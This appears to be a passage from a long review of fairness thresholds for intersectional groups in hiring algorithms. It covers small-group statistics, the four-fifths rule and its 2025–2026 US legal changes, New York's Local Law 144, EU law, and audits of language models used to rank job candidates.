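*The Intersectionality Problem for Algorithmic Fairness* describes a dilemma that gets worse with every added attribute, because $n$ yes-or-no attributes produce $2^n$ intersectional groups. A plausible European list of three yes-or-no attributes, three genders, nine ethnic backgrounds and 12 nationalities produces 2,592 groups, before counting age. Even if applicants were spread evenly, an employer would need 64,800 of them to have 25 in each group.

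Leaving out an attribute can hide harm to people with a particular combination of attributes, but each added attribute divides people into smaller groups and makes every group's figure less informative. In a group of one person, accuracy is either 0% or 100%. Like Kong, *Alternative Fairness and Accuracy Optimization in Criminal Justice* (2025) finds no clear point at which to stop dividing people.

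*The Intersectionality Problem* sets three requirements for a solution to the problem of small groups. The standard of fairness should not be lower for disadvantaged groups. A measure should apply one idea of fairness consistently and exempt no one. Nobody should be able to improve a score by collecting less data or making predictions they know to be wrong. The usual remedies for small groups have trouble meeting at least one of these requirements.

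### Leaving small groups out, or counting them less

The simplest remedy is a minimum group size, but it can exclude many intersectional groups. In *A structured regression approach for evaluating model performance across intersectional subgroups*, Herlihy, Truong and colleagues (2024) describe a dataset of 5,000 diabetes patients that includes 2,689 women and 620 women over 80, but only six Hispanic women over 80. Of the 32 groups by gender, age and ethnicity, eight have fewer than ten people, and a minimum of 25 would exclude nearly half. *Can You Rely on Your Model Evaluation?* (2023) applied a minimum of 100 people to census data, which left the table of intersectional results very sparse.

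If auditors checked only groups with at least 30 applicants, they would have only gender and ethnicity to check on the shortlist, and it passes on both. Auditors sometimes merge small groups into an "other" category instead, but good results for one group can then hide bad results for another.

Weighting by size, as Kearns and colleagues do, keeps every group in the audit. But it gives small groups less protection and, according to *The Intersectionality Problem*, can discourage data collection. Suppose a model is right for 15% of people in one group and 85% of people overall. If the group makes up 1% of the data, its score is its share times the accuracy gap, or 0.01 × 0.70 = 0.007. If collecting more data raises the group's share to 20%, the score becomes 0.14. (The paper gives 0.014, apparently a slip.) With a limit of 0.05, the same model passes before the extra data is added and fails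 afterwards. Better data might also improve the model, but under-representing the group would be an easier way to pass.

### Borrowing information from other groups

An auditor can also steady a small group's estimate by combining it with data from other groups. In a simple version, the estimate for group $g$ is

$$w_g r_g+(1-w_g)\bar r,\qquad w_g=\frac{\tau^2}{\tau^2+\sigma_g^2}$$

where $\tau^2$ is the variance of the true rates across groups. If true rates typically differ from the average by five percentage points, the weight on minority women's own rate is about 0.28. Their estimated selection rate moves from 16% to 18.9%, close to the average of 20%. With 100 times as many applicants, it would be 16.1%.

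Herlihy and colleagues use a more flexible version, a regression that predicts each group's result from its individual attributes and every combination of them. A penalty shrinks effects the data don't support. On the diabetes data and speech-recognition data, this was considerably more accurate than estimating each group separately, especially for small groups. *Bayesian Modeling of Intersectional Fairness* (2018) had already found that a related method gave steadier fairness estimates when data were sparse.

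However, pooling can hide the kind of harm Crenshaw described. For the shortlist of ten majority women and ten minority men, a model that used only the separate effects of gender and ethnicity would estimate a selection rate of 20% for all four groups, although two of them got no places. Herlihy and colleagues include combinations of attributes for this reason, but when groups are small, the penalty can still shrink the estimate of a real effect towards zero.

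*Small Area Bayesian Dynamic Borrowing* (2026), on American school assessments, warns that borrowing equally everywhere can bias results for the marginalised groups that differ most from the average. Its method adjusts the amount of borrowing to the data. Lower average error doesn't guarantee a reliable estimate for any one group. *Prediction-Powered Inference Across Many Tasks for AI Evaluation & Social Science Research* (2026) makes the same point about estimates for individual tasks. As of September 2026, *Prediction-Powered Smoothing and Validation for Disaggregated AI Evaluation* (2026) still treated the choice of model and the amount of smoothing as open practical questions. An auditor who chose the model and smoothing after seeing the results could make a gap look larger or smaller.

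### Intervals and significance tests

Instead of changing a small group's estimate, an auditor can report how uncertain it is. *The Intersectionality Problem* compares each group with a fixed standard, such as a minimum accuracy, using the interval

$$m\pm1.64\sqrt{\frac{m(1-m)}{n}}$$

where $m$ is the group's observed rate and $n$ its size. An "optimist" presumes that the model is fair and objects only if the upper end of the interval is below the standard. A "pessimist" presumes that it is unfair and approves only if the lower end is above it.

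For the minority women on the shortlist, the interval runs from 4% to 28%. If the required selection rate is 18%, the optimist passes the list and the pessimist fails it. If there were 2,500 minority women and the same 16% were selected, the interval would be about 15% to 17%, and the list would fail both tests. An employer judged by the optimist's rule would therefore do better with less data. In tests on 18 datasets, however, accuracy and fairness scores tended to rise as the researchers restored data on the group that determined the score. But they measured accuracy partly on people the models had trained on, so this is weak evidence of how the models would perform on new people.

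A significance test measures how often chance would produce a gap this large. A lottery would give minority women five places on average, with a standard deviation of 1.74, so four places is 0.57 standard deviations short. A common cut-off, which American courts have also used, is about two standard deviations. In the exact calculation, a list fails the test at the 5% level only if minority women get one place or none. A list that gave them two places and the other three groups six each would pass, with an impact ratio of 0.33.

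Testing many groups makes this worse. At the 5% level, testing 2,592 groups would produce about 130 false alarms even if the model were perfectly fair. The simplest correction divides the 5% by the number of tests. Even with four groups, that lowers the threshold to 1.25% for each, and only the complete exclusion of minority women would count as evidence of unfairness.

*Size-adaptive Hypothesis Testing for Fairness* (Ferrara, Cozzi and colleagues, 2025) calculates the group size below which no result would count as evidence of a disadvantage. Its method uses a standard large-sample test when there are at least 30 people with each outcome, both inside and outside the group. Otherwise, it simulates which underlying rates are plausible given the data. If a system rejects 30% of people overall, six people in a group of ten must be rejected to show a disadvantage. If it rejects half overall,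 nine must be rejected. If it rejects 90%, even rejecting all 34 people in a group would not be enough.

They compared this test with a fixed limit of ten percentage points on 20 random splits of the COMPAS arrest records. For one small group, the fixed limit indicated unfairness in about half of the splits, while the test consistently found too little evidence. In census data, the test detected a gap in a large group that the fixed limit missed. Ferrara (2026) concludes in *Statistical and Structural Approaches to Algorithmic Fairness* that comparing a single estimate with a fixed threshold produces false alarms in small groups and misses disparities in large ones.

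Ferrara and colleagues are only partly right that their decision threshold is "no longer arbitrary". Someone still chooses the significance level, and they test whether a disparity is zero, not whether it is small enough to accept. With a million applicants in four equal groups and 200,000 places, if minority women got 49,500 places instead of 50,000, they would be nearly three standard deviations below the expected number, even though their selection rate would be 99% of the average.

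The absence of a significant gap is weak evidence of fair treatment when groups are small. *Overcoming the Resolution Limit* found about 27 significant gaps among 35 groups in COMPAS but almost none in German Credit. The German Credit audits had only 500 people to test, so an auditor should call most of those groups unresolved rather than fairly treated.

More data is the best remedy when an employer can get it. If the split of 6, 5, 5 and 4 occurred in each of 100 similar vacancies, the total number of minority women would be 5.7 standard deviations below expectation, although no single list would be suspicious. Opposite biases in different jobs could still cancel out, as they nearly did in BIOS.

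### A threshold borrowed from another population

A threshold can fail to transfer even between populations of the same size. Jafta, Fabris-Rotelli and colleagues (2026), in *A fairness threshold is not a portable standard*, study yes-or-no decisions, such as loan approvals, about people in different neighbourhoods. They don't consider ranked lists or intersectional groups.

Their measure compares pairs of people with similar qualifications, after removing the part of those qualifications associated with location. Leaving aside the uncertainty in its inputs, the score is

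$$T=\frac{\sum w_{ij}\,|\pi_i-\pi_j|\,\Delta_{ij}}{\sum w_{ij}}$$

where $w_{ij}$ is larger for more similar pairs and $\pi_i$ is the estimated proportion of protected-group members where person $i$ lives. $\Delta_{ij}$ is 1 if only the person from the area with the higher proportion gets the bad outcome, and 0 otherwise.

Even a fair system, which treats all applicants identically, scores above zero, and its score is higher in a more segregated city. Suppose every applicant has a 20% chance of rejection. In any pair, the chance that only the person from the area with the larger protected share is rejected is 0.2 × 0.8, or 16%. If 60% of residents in one area and 20% in the other are in the protected group, the pair adds 0.4 × 0.16 = 0.064 to the score on average. If the shares are 30% and 20%, it adds 0.016.

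Outcomes can also cluster for legitimate reasons, such as local job markets, and a cluster may overlap by chance with where the protected group lives. Jafta and colleagues simulated cities of 800 people, with 500 cities in most tests. They set a threshold that 5% of fair cities without such clustering would exceed, then applied it to cities with clustering. They also calibrated a separate threshold for each city. The table shows how often each audit judged a city unfair.

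| Information available to the auditor | Threshold | Fair cities | Unfair cities |
|---|---|---|---|
| True qualifications and neighbourhood make-up | Borrowed | 21.0% | 68.4% |
| True qualifications and neighbourhood make-up | Calibrated | 6.2% | 43.8% |
| Estimates, as in a real audit | Borrowed | 9.2% | 27.4% |
| Estimates, as in a real audit | Calibrated | 3.4% | 22.4% |

Calibration brought false alarms close to the intended 5% but missed more unfair cities. In a realistic audit it detected only about one in five of them, so Jafta and colleagues warn that passing is weak evidence of fairness. With true information, the borrowed threshold wrongly flagged 25.0% of fair cities with 400 people as unfair, and still flagged 17.8% of those with 1,600.

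They chose two of the simulated cities to show how a borrowed threshold can fail in both directions:

| | City A | City B |
|---|---|---|
| Truth | Fair | Unfair |
| Observed score | 0.0468 | 0.0405 |
| Average score if decisions there were fair | 0.0455 | 0.0363 |
| City's own threshold | 0.0508 | 0.0396 |
| Borrowed threshold | 0.0441 | 0.0441 |

The borrowed threshold condemns City A and clears City B. The calibrated thresholds get both right.

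### Declaring the comparison in advance

Jafta and colleagues want regulators to standardise the procedure instead of the number. Their protocol has six steps:

1. Declare which qualifications make people comparable.
2. Declare what a fair system would look like in this population, including how much outcomes may vary by area.
3. Model where the protected group lives, and how qualifications vary by location, without using the outcomes under audit.
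4. Compute the disparity, with its uncertainty.
5. Simulate fair outcomes for the same people many times, and compare the observed disparity with the results.
6. Report the verdict together with the declarations behind it.

The first two steps are moral and practical judgements, which the protocol assigns to a regulator working with experts and affected people. For example, location is a legitimate factor in the price of flood insurance, but living in a poor neighbourhood is not a legitimate reason to lower someone's credit score. The group must make these judgements before seeing the outcomes; otherwise, someone could adjust the definition of fairness until the system passed.

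The second declaration can determine whether a city passes. In simulations where the auditor had true information, assuming that a fair world has no legitimate clustering led to false alarms in 15.9% of fair cities. Jafta and colleagues then allowed smooth regional variation, described by a grid of points. A three-by-three grid detected 46.6% of unfair cities, with false alarms in 4.4% of fair ones. A five-by-five grid detected only 14.6% of unfair cities, because it allowed finer local differences and so counted much of the unfairness as legitimate. City B might pass under a finer grid. Outcome data can't establish which differences are legitimate, so under the protocol auditors also report results for coarser and finer grids.

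A similar procedure for the shortlist would start by stating what the four groups are and which applicants are comparable. A lottery can serve as the fair world only if applicants in every group are equally suitable on average. An employer might argue that relevant experience differs between groups, and someone would have to decide whether that difference is legitimate or itself the result of discrimination.

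Calibration also doesn't determine how much real disparity is acceptable. If the threshold is calibrated to a fair lottery, the minimum impact ratio for a list of 20 would be about 0.14, so some lists with only two minority women would pass. For 2,000 places, the minimum would be about 0.86. A ratio of 0.85 for that many places would probably reflect a real difference in treatment, and a regulator or employer would still have to decide whether to tolerate it.

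## Thresholds in law and regulation

The threshold of 0.8 in the shortlist example comes from American employment law, where officials first used it to decide which employers to investigate. The federal government is now abandoning it. New York City makes employers publish impact ratios for intersectional groups but sets no minimum, and European Union law has no general numerical threshold for discrimination.

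### From California to the federal guidelines

Title VII of the Civil Rights Act of 1964 forbids employers to discriminate by race, colour, religion, sex or national origin. In *Griggs v Duke Power* (1971), the Supreme Court applied it to requirements that look neutral. Duke Power required a high school education or a passing score on a general intelligence test for certain jobs. Both requirements excluded Black applicants more often, and neither was significantly related to how well people did the work. The Court held that the requirements were unlawful even without intent to discriminate. American lawyers call this kind of discrimination disparate impact, and European lawyers call it indirect discrimination.

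The Court did not say how large a difference had to be to count. California's Fair Employment Practice Commission put the question to a committee of testing specialists, and its guidelines of October 1972 included the 80% figure. The testing consultant Dan Biddle later described the figure as the result of two compromises. By his account, the committee would have preferred a statistical test but thought it impractical for the state's investigators, and 80% was a compromise between people who wanted 70% and people who wanted 90%.

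Four federal agencies, including the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC), adopted the four-fifths threshold in 1978 as part of the Uniform Guidelines on Employee Selection Procedures. Under the text in the Code of Federal Regulations (2010), the agencies generally treat a group's selection rate as evidence of adverse impact if it is below four fifths of the highest group's rate, but not if it is above. However, a smaller gap can still count as evidence if it is statistically and practically significant, and a larger gap may not count if it is based on small numbers.

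The EEOC's *Questions & Answers* on the guidelines describes the four-fifths figure as a rule of thumb, not a legal definition. In one example, an employer hires 16 of 80 white applicants (20%) and three of 20 Black applicants (15%), a ratio of 0.75. The agencies would not infer adverse impact, because hiring one more Black applicant in place of a white one would make the Black selection rate higher than the white rate. In another example, an employer rejects anyone with an arrest record, which excludes 10% of Hispanic applicants and 4% of non-Hispanic white applicants. The ratio of the pass rates is 0.94, but the agencies would still find adverse impact, because Hispanic applicants are two and a half times as likely to be rejected.

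Under the same document, employers need not compare subgroups such as Black women and white men, so applying the 0.8 limit to minority women's ratio of 0.67 extends the rule further than the agencies required. The agencies reasoned that a neutral procedure with no adverse impact by race or by sex was unlikely to have one on a subgroup. The shortlist of ten majority women and ten minority men shows how that reasoning can fail. The agencies did add that the apparent exclusion of a subgroup might suggest discrimination.

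### What a failed test leads to

A disparate-impact case has three steps. The applicant must show that a particular practice causes a disparity. The employer can then show that the practice is related to the job and consistent with business necessity. If the employer succeeds, the applicant can still win by pointing to an equally effective alternative that has less disparate impact and that the employer refuses to adopt. The four-fifths rule applies only to the first step.

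An employer can meet the four-fifths threshold in its final selections and still face a discrimination claim over an earlier stage. In *Connecticut v Teal* (1982), 54% of Black candidates and 80% of white candidates passed a written test for promotion, a ratio of 0.68. The state then promoted 23% of the Black candidates and 14% of the white ones. The Supreme Court let the claim go ahead because the test had blocked individual Black candidates. An employer could face the same problem with a ranker that excludes people early on, even if recruiters later correct the imbalance in final selections.

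Raghavan and Kim, writing in the *Georgetown Law Technology Review*, observe that many efforts to make hiring algorithms fair cite the four-fifths rule as a measure of legal compliance. Some software toolkits label the ratio "disparate impact", the name of the whole legal claim. But a vendor that reports a ratio of 0.85 has not shown that its tool predicts job performance, or that no better tool exists. The EEOC's *Title VII and AI* (2023) gave employers a similar warning about software and suggested asking vendors how they had tested for adverse impact. The agency removed the document from its website in January 2025.

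### The Justice Department's opinion

In April 2025, President Trump ordered federal agencies to stop relying on disparate impact as far as possible. *Constitutionality of Disparate-Impact Liability Under Title VII*, issued by the Justice Department's Office of Legal Counsel on 9 June 2026, concludes that the Uniform Guidelines are unconstitutional because they make employers liable for unequal results regardless of likely intent.

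The argument is that nearly every job requirement affects some protected group more than another, so an employer who can be liable for statistical disparities has a reason to make decisions by race. The main example is *Ricci v DeStefano* (2009), in which New Haven, Connecticut, threw out the results of promotion exams for firefighters because white candidates had done better. On the lieutenants' exam, 58% of white, 32% of Black and 20% of Hispanic candidates passed, so the Black and Hispanic pass rates were 0.54 and 0.34 times the white rate. The Supreme Court ruled that failing the four-fifths test did not justify discarding the results, since the city could have defended the exams as related to the job.

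The Office of Legal Counsel would keep disparate impact only as a way of detecting probable intentional discrimination, and sets three conditions:

- An employer's justification need only be reasonable. Aptitude tests, background checks and similar procedures count as job-related unless someone shows otherwise.
- The applicant must prove that the specific practice caused the disparity.
- Any alternative must serve the employer's purpose just as well, at no greater cost.

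Most of the criticism is about what the guidelines require after a failed test. An employer whose selection process has an adverse impact must justify it with a validation study, and by the opinion's count, one type of study alone has 34 "essential" documentation requirements. The opinion does not propose an alternative to the 0.8 threshold.

Two points in the opinion matter for anyone training a ranker. First, it treats even a race-neutral change as intentional discrimination if the purpose is to alter the racial balance. On that view, a fairness term in training could be unlawful although the finished ranker never sees an applicant's ethnicity. (Re-ranking was already risky. Since 1991, Title VII has forbidden employers to adjust the scores of employment tests, or use different cut-offs, by race or sex. If a ranker's score counts as a test, methods such as Div-Rank would be hard to defend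 in American hiring.)

To show an equally effective alternative, the applicant would need to find a ranker with less disparity and no loss of quality. LambdaFair slightly lowered NDCG on the German Credit data, so an employer could refuse it. The moderate fairness limits tested by Mahapatra and colleagues did not seem to lower quality, so they would be a stronger basis for a claim. Under this reading of the law, the threshold applies to lost quality and is set at zero, and whatever disparity remains is acceptable.

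### The case for counting

Burrows (2026), the EEOC's former chair, makes the opposite case in *A Labor Day Prescription for Preserving Fair Employment in the Digital Age*. She warns that hiring software can reject qualified people for reasons even the employer cannot explain. She regards disparate-impact law as one of the few existing tools for holding anyone responsible, because it provides a way to test whether a screening device measures what the job requires.

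A test of intent is poorly suited to software. Suppose a ranker has learned to mark down gaps in employment, and these gaps are most common among minority women. The company may not know that the ranker disadvantages them. A rejected applicant sees only her own rejection, so someone has to compare selection rates across many applicants to find the pattern. The Office of Legal Counsel still allows statistics as evidence of intentional discrimination, but an employer that did not intend to discriminate and had a plausible reason for using the ranker would probably win.

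The two sides are partly worried about different responses to the same number. The Office of Legal Counsel objects to an employer seeing a ratio of 0.67 and swapping in a minority woman because of her ethnicity. But an employer could also investigate, learn that employment gaps don't predict performance, and improve the ranker by dropping them for everyone. The threat of liability encourages both responses, and the office's opinion relies on court cases and legal scholarship rather than data on how often employers choose candidates by ethnicity. *Ricci* shows that employers do sometimes make race-based decisions to avoid liability, but also that Title VII already forbade this in that case, which weakens the argument that the whole framework must be abolished.

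The same dispute extends to data collection. Since 1966, American companies with at least 100 employees have had to send the EEOC an annual count of their workforce by job category, race and sex. The form counts men and women separately within each racial group, making it a rare source of intersectional figures. On 21 July 2026 the commission voted 2–1 to propose ending it (Olson and Savage, 2026, *US civil rights agency moves to end demographic data collection*, Associated Press). The chair, Andrea Lucas, said the reports may "encourage employers to engage in discrimination". Commissioner Kalpana Kotagal, who voted against, said the change would cripple the agency's ability to protect workers. The agency also objects to the burden on employers, which it estimates at 5.2 million hours and $273 million a year. The EEOC's (2026) proposal was open for comment until 24 August.

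### Where the rule stands

The Uniform Guidelines were being removed but were not entirely gone by early December 2026. The Office of Personnel Management (OPM), which sets hiring rules for the federal civil service, was the first to act on the opinion. It removed the guidelines from its regulations effective 31 July. NT Lakis, which gives this date in *OPM Removes Uniform Guidelines References From Federal Hiring Regulations*, expects little practical effect on private employers.

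The National Law Review's *The EEOC’s Regulatory Agenda* (2026) reports that the EEOC planned to rescind its version in November 2026, effective January 2027. The agency sent the rescission to the White House for review in October, according to Law360's *EEOC Poised To Withdraw Disparate Impact Guidance*. It does not seem to have issued a final rule yet.

Rescinding the guidelines will change less than it might seem. The EEOC's *Statement of Regulatory and Deregulatory Priorities* (2026) notes that Title VII lets the agency make binding rules only on procedure, recordkeeping and reporting. The guidelines were therefore never law, although courts often followed them. Congress wrote disparate impact into the statute in 1991, and the National Law Review points out that private plaintiffs and state agencies can still enforce it. Employers will lose an official method of proving that a test is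 job-related, but courts may keep using that method, or the figure of 0.8, because both are familiar.

According to Mondaq's *Equal Employment Opportunity Commission Releases Revised National Enforcement Plan*, the federal agency will use disparate impact as little as possible, so applicants with such claims will usually have to bring them without its help. But Bloomberg Government's *DOJ Unintentional Bias Memo Confounds Employers on Hiring Tests* (2026) cautions employers not to treat the Justice Department's opinion as permission to stop monitoring their selection tools.

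State law may preserve the four-fifths threshold, since California's employment regulations have long adopted by reference the 1978 federal guidelines that contain it. The California Civil Rights Council's *Final Unmodified Text of Proposed Employment Regulations Regarding Automated-Decision Systems* (2025) explicitly applies the state's discrimination law to hiring software and makes an employer's bias testing relevant if someone sues, but it does not set a fairness threshold for ranking models.

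### New York's audits without a passing mark

New York City's Local Law 144, which the city began to enforce in July 2023, covers software that substantially assists or replaces human judgement in hiring and promotion. An employer may use such a tool only if an independent auditor has checked it for bias within the past year and the employer has published a summary of the audit. The summary must give impact ratios by sex, by race or ethnicity, and by every combination of the two.

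Local Law 144 sets no minimum ratio, so an employer would satisfy it by publishing the shortlist's ratio of 0.67 for minority women, or even a ratio of zero. The law relies on publicity and other discrimination laws to deal with a bad result.

The city's rules also let an auditor leave out any group that makes up less than 2% of the data, which could be as many as 199 people out of 10,000. For a tool that gives scores, the audit compares the share of each group that scores above the median, regardless of the employer's actual cut-off. Suppose 100 applicants include 25 each of majority men, majority women, minority men and minority women, and the numbers scoring above the median are 13, 13, 12 and 12. The published ratio would be 0.92, even if the top 20 included no minority women.

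In *Null Compliance* (2024), researchers checked 391 employers and found only 18 audit reports and 13 notices to applicants. They could not tell how many of the others were breaking the law, because employers decide for themselves whether a tool influences decisions enough to be covered. Employers with poor audit results have an incentive to decide that their tools are not covered.

The city has done little to check compliance. The New York State Comptroller reported in December 2025 that the responsible department had received only two complaints about such tools. The department had reviewed 32 companies and identified one case of non-compliance, while the Comptroller's auditors found at least 17 potential cases among the same companies. Fines are at most $500 for a first violation and $1,500 for later ones, so a large employer might reasonably prefer the fine to the publicity.

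### Two audits of hiring software

*Evaluating the Promise and Pitfalls of LLMs in Hiring Decisions* (Anzenberg, Samajpati and colleagues, 2025) applied Local Law 144's audit method to nine general-purpose language models, which scored about 10,000 real pairs of candidates and jobs. It compared the results with those of Match Score, a product trained specifically for hiring. All four researchers work for Eightfold.ai, which sells Match Score.

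The software first removed names and other personal details from the résumés. Anyone who scored at or above a model's median counted as selected. The table gives the lowest impact ratio for five of the ten systems.

| System | By gender | By race | By race and gender |
|---|---|---|---|
| Match Score | 0.933 | 0.957 | 0.906 |
| GPT-4o | 0.997 | 0.774 | 0.773 |
| GPT-4.1 | 0.873 | 0.718 | 0.603 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.851 | 0.773 | 0.616 |
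| DeepSeek R1 | 0.850 | 0.809 | 0.620 |

DeepSeek R1 is a real example of the pattern in the shortlist. It passed a threshold of 0.8 on gender and on race but fell well below it for intersectional groups. Every language model, but not Match Score, fell below 0.8 on the intersectional measure. (The paper's text gives the lowest intersectional ratio as 0.62, but its table lists 0.603 for GPT-4.1.)

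The comparison is less decisive than it looks because Match Score's headline ratio of 0.906 seems to leave out Native American men, whose ratio in the detailed results is 0.897. The same group accounts for GPT-4o's ratio of 0.773. Without them, GPT-4o's lowest ratio would be 0.814, and the model would pass.

The median is also a generous cut-off. Because of ties, Match Score "selected" between 62% and 70% of every intersectional group, and an employer who interviews only the top 5% could see quite different impact ratios. Since no model received race or gender as an input, the gaps must come from what remained in the résumés. They might reflect proxies for race, real differences in experience, or both, and impact ratios can't distinguish between these causes.

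Match Score was also more accurate, scoring 0.85 against 0.77 for the best language models on a measure where random guessing scores 0.5. Accuracy here meant agreement with which candidates had got an interview, an offer or a job. If recruiters had seen Match Score's ratings when they made those decisions, some of the agreement would be circular. Newer versions have since replaced all nine language models, so the ratios are weak evidence about current ones. The more lasting finding is that GPT-4o treated men and women almost identically but left a wide gap by race.

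Yashwant, Dubey and colleagues (2026), most of them employees of the staffing company ManpowerGroup, used language models to write 100 résumés for their audit, *Counterfactual Bias Testing for Application Tracking Systems*. They then made nine variants of each résumé, each changing one signal, such as gender, age or disability, while keeping the qualifications the same. This isolates the effect of the signal, which Anzenberg and colleagues could not do. But the audit leaves out race, and because it changes only one attribute at a time, it would miss a bias specific to a combination of attributes, such as one against older women.

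Yashwant and colleagues used a ranking model to order the candidates for five jobs. Scores and places on the shortlist stayed within their limits for every résumé variant. Average change in rank and NDCG gave borderline results, including one for the neutral résumés with no signal added, which suggests the limit captured ordinary variation as well as bias. They base their limits partly on the four-fifths rule and report each result against a strict limit for researchers and a relaxed one for executives and lawyers. A ranker could therefore meet the relaxed limit but fail the strict one.

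### European law

Under European Union law, a neutral rule that puts a group at a "particular disadvantage" must be an appropriate and necessary way to achieve a legitimate aim. The law doesn't set a ratio for deciding what counts as a disadvantage. In *Seymour-Smith* (1999), the EU's Court of Justice considered a British rule that employees needed two years' service before they could claim unfair dismissal. About 77% of men and 69% of women qualified, a ratio of 0.89. The Court doubted that this gap was enough by itself, but added that a smaller gap could be enough if it persisted for years. Britain's House of Lords later held, by a majority, that the gap did need justifying and that the government had justified it. An American agency using the four-fifths rule would generally not have taken up the case, because the ratio was above 0.8.

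This flexibility lets judges consider what is at stake and how long a gap has lasted. But it gives developers very little guidance on what threshold to meet, and courts in two countries could reach different conclusions about the same ranker.

The EU's AI Act adds duties for developers but sets no numerical fairness threshold. It classes software that filters or evaluates job applicants as high-risk. Developers of high-risk systems must examine their training and test data for biases that could lead to unlawful discrimination, and take appropriate measures to detect, prevent and reduce them. These duties were due to apply from 2 August 2026. The EU's "digital omnibus", a package of amendments, postponed them to 2 December 2027 for recruitment software, partly because the technical standards explaining how to comply were late.

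Checking for intersectional bias requires data that European employers often don't have. Ethnicity, health and sexual orientation are special categories under EU data protection law, which generally forbids processing them without a specific justification. Sex is not a special category, so a developer can compare men with women fairly easily but needs an exception to compare minority women with majority men.

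The AI Act provides an exception that lets a developer process special categories of personal data when this is strictly necessary to detect and correct bias, and only if other data, including synthetic or anonymised data, would not be enough. The developer must restrict access to the data, not share it with other parties, record why it was needed, and delete it once the bias has been corrected. The exception suits a training penalty or an audit, but it is much less clear that it would let an employer feed each applicant's ethnicity into a re-ranker for every vacancy.

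In Europe, re-ranking could also be challenged under case law on preferences for women. In *Kalanke* (1995), the Court of Justice rejected a rule that automatically preferred women over equally qualified men where women were under-represented. In *Abrahamsson* (2000), it rejected a preference for women who were sufficiently qualified but less qualified than a male rival. Shortlisting comes before a job offer, but a fixed minimum for women on a shortlist would invite the same objection if it promoted candidates with lower scores.

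### Whether courts recognise combined groups

An impact ratio for minority women has limited legal use if courts will not hear a claim from minority women as a group. American courts have moved some way from the decision that Crenshaw criticised. In *Jefferies v Harris County Community Action Association* (1980), a federal appeals court accepted that an employer could discriminate against Black women without discriminating against Black men or white women. In *Frappied v Affinity Gaming Black Hawk* (2020), another appeals court allowed women over 40 who had lost casino jobs to bring a disparate-impact claim based on sex and age combined.

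Some judges have limited how many attributes a discrimination claim can combine. In *Judge v Marsh* (1986), a federal district court allowed two but no more, because it feared an endless multiplication of groups. An auditor who tests combinations of race, sex and disability may therefore find a disparity that a court would decline to consider. California removed some of this uncertainty in 2024 by amending its discrimination law to cover any combination of protected characteristics.

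The EU's Court of Justice took a narrower view in *Parris v Trinity College Dublin* (2016). An Irish pension scheme paid a survivor's pension to a partner only if the couple had married or entered a civil partnership before the employee turned 60. Ireland did not recognise civil partnerships until Parris was over 60, so he and other gay men of his generation could never have qualified. The Court found no discrimination by sexual orientation or age, and held that the two grounds combined could not amount to discrimination if neither did separately.

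The same reasoning might permit a ranker that meets the fairness threshold for gender and for ethnicity separately but excludes minority women. The EU's 2023 directive on pay transparency recognises discrimination that combines sex with another protected ground, but it covers pay, so it wouldn't directly help someone left off a shortlist.

### A stated margin

Some researchers want regulation to state a fairness threshold, or margin, and how sure an auditor must be that a system stays within it. The four-fifths rule states only the threshold. The required level of certainty matters because results for small groups often miss the threshold by chance.

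Anzenberg and colleagues put intervals around their impact ratios with a standard approximation. For two groups with selection rates $s_g$ and $s_h$ and sizes $n_g$ and $n_h$, the 95% interval for the logarithm of the ratio is

$$\ln\frac{s_g}{s_h}\pm1.96\sqrt{\frac{1-s_g}{n_g s_g}+\frac{1-s_h}{n_h s_h}}$$

For minority women and majority men on the shortlist, this gives an interval of 0.21 to 2.1 for the ratio. The approximation is rough for such small groups, but the interval is clearly too wide to establish whether the ranker is within a margin of 0.8. With a hundred times as many applicants and the same selection rates, the interval would run from 0.60 to 0.75, and the ranker would clearly fail.

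A stricter margin also requires more data. Suppose a vendor must show with 95% confidence that the true ratio of two groups' selection rates is above 0.8, and the observed rate is 20% in both groups. The vendor would need about 435 applicants in each group, or about 1,950 for a margin of 0.9. Many intersectional groups will never reach that size at a single employer, so the rule would have to allow either pooled data from several employers or a finding of "not shown".

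The pay transparency directive is a precedent for numerical thresholds in European equality law. An employer must carry out a joint pay assessment with workers' representatives if average pay for men and women in the same category of work differs by at least 5% and the employer neither justifies the gap nor corrects it within six months. Like the four-fifths rule, the 5% threshold determines who must explain a disparity, and a smaller gap can still be unlawful.

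## Who should set the threshold

Legislators chose the 5% in the pay directive, and California's testing specialists reached 80% by compromise. Both figures give an employer a target, but neither comes with an argument for choosing it over a slightly higher or lower number.

In *Fair Enough?*, Regoli, Castelnovo and colleagues (2023) describe the threshold problem, in which a developer can calculate a disparity precisely and still not know whether it is small enough. They ask on what grounds anyone could decide, but leave the question open. They think a demand for fair algorithms means very little until society has made further choices, such as which groups to protect, which combinations of attributes to check first and how much disparity to accept. They see most of these choices as social rather than technical.

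They also note that it matters whether the limit applies to a ratio or a difference. The shortlist's ratio of 0.67 fails a threshold of 0.8, but the difference in selection rates is eight percentage points. That passes the ten-point limit that *I think this is fair* (Luo, Nakao and colleagues, 2026) describes as a common standard among AI developers. For very selective jobs, a ten-point limit can allow an employer to exclude a group entirely. If an employer picks 50 of 1,000 applicants from four equal groups and takes no minority women, the other three groups could each have a selection rate of 6.7%, and the list would still pass.

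An earlier generation of researchers could not resolve similar questions. After the Civil Rights Act of 1964, American specialists in educational and employment testing developed many statistical definitions of fairness, and by the mid-1970s they knew the definitions conflicted. Most of the work had stopped by the end of the decade. Regoli and colleagues think this was partly because nobody could agree on the ethical and legal principles behind the definitions.

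### Developers

In practice, developers often set the threshold. According to Luo and colleagues, AI experts usually choose which attributes to protect, how to measure fairness and how much disparity to allow, often borrowing the 80% figure from American law.

People choosing a limit need information that developers have. For example, someone who asks for an impact ratio of 0.95 on a list of 20 may not realise that 0.7 would require the same even split. A developer can also say which limits a ranker is likely to reach and how much ranking quality it would lose by meeting them.

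But this knowledge doesn't determine how much disparity is acceptable, and developers have an interest in where the limit is set. The shortlist passes some measures and fails others, so a developer who sees the results first can pick a measure that it passes. Regoli and colleagues warn about this kind of cherry-picking, which researchers call "fairwashing". Declaring the measure and the limit before seeing any results, as in the protocol proposed by Jafta and colleagues, would prevent most of it, but the developer would still choose the limit.

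Regoli and colleagues work at a bank, Intesa Sanpaolo, and write mostly from the developer's point of view, so *Fair Enough?* is partly a request from developers for someone else to set the threshold. Until someone does, every ranker put into use will still have some level of disparity. If a developer publishes a provisional limit, others can at least dispute it, which they can't do with a fairness weight.

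### Employers and recruitment platforms

An employer knows more than a developer about a particular vacancy, including how much harm a weaker candidate could do. It can compare the ranked list with the people it eventually hires, and it usually has to answer for the result. Developers may already have little control over the decision. At a panel in October 2025, the researcher Anna Gatzioura said that developers sometimes get the blame for bias although people much higher up set the deadlines and priorities.

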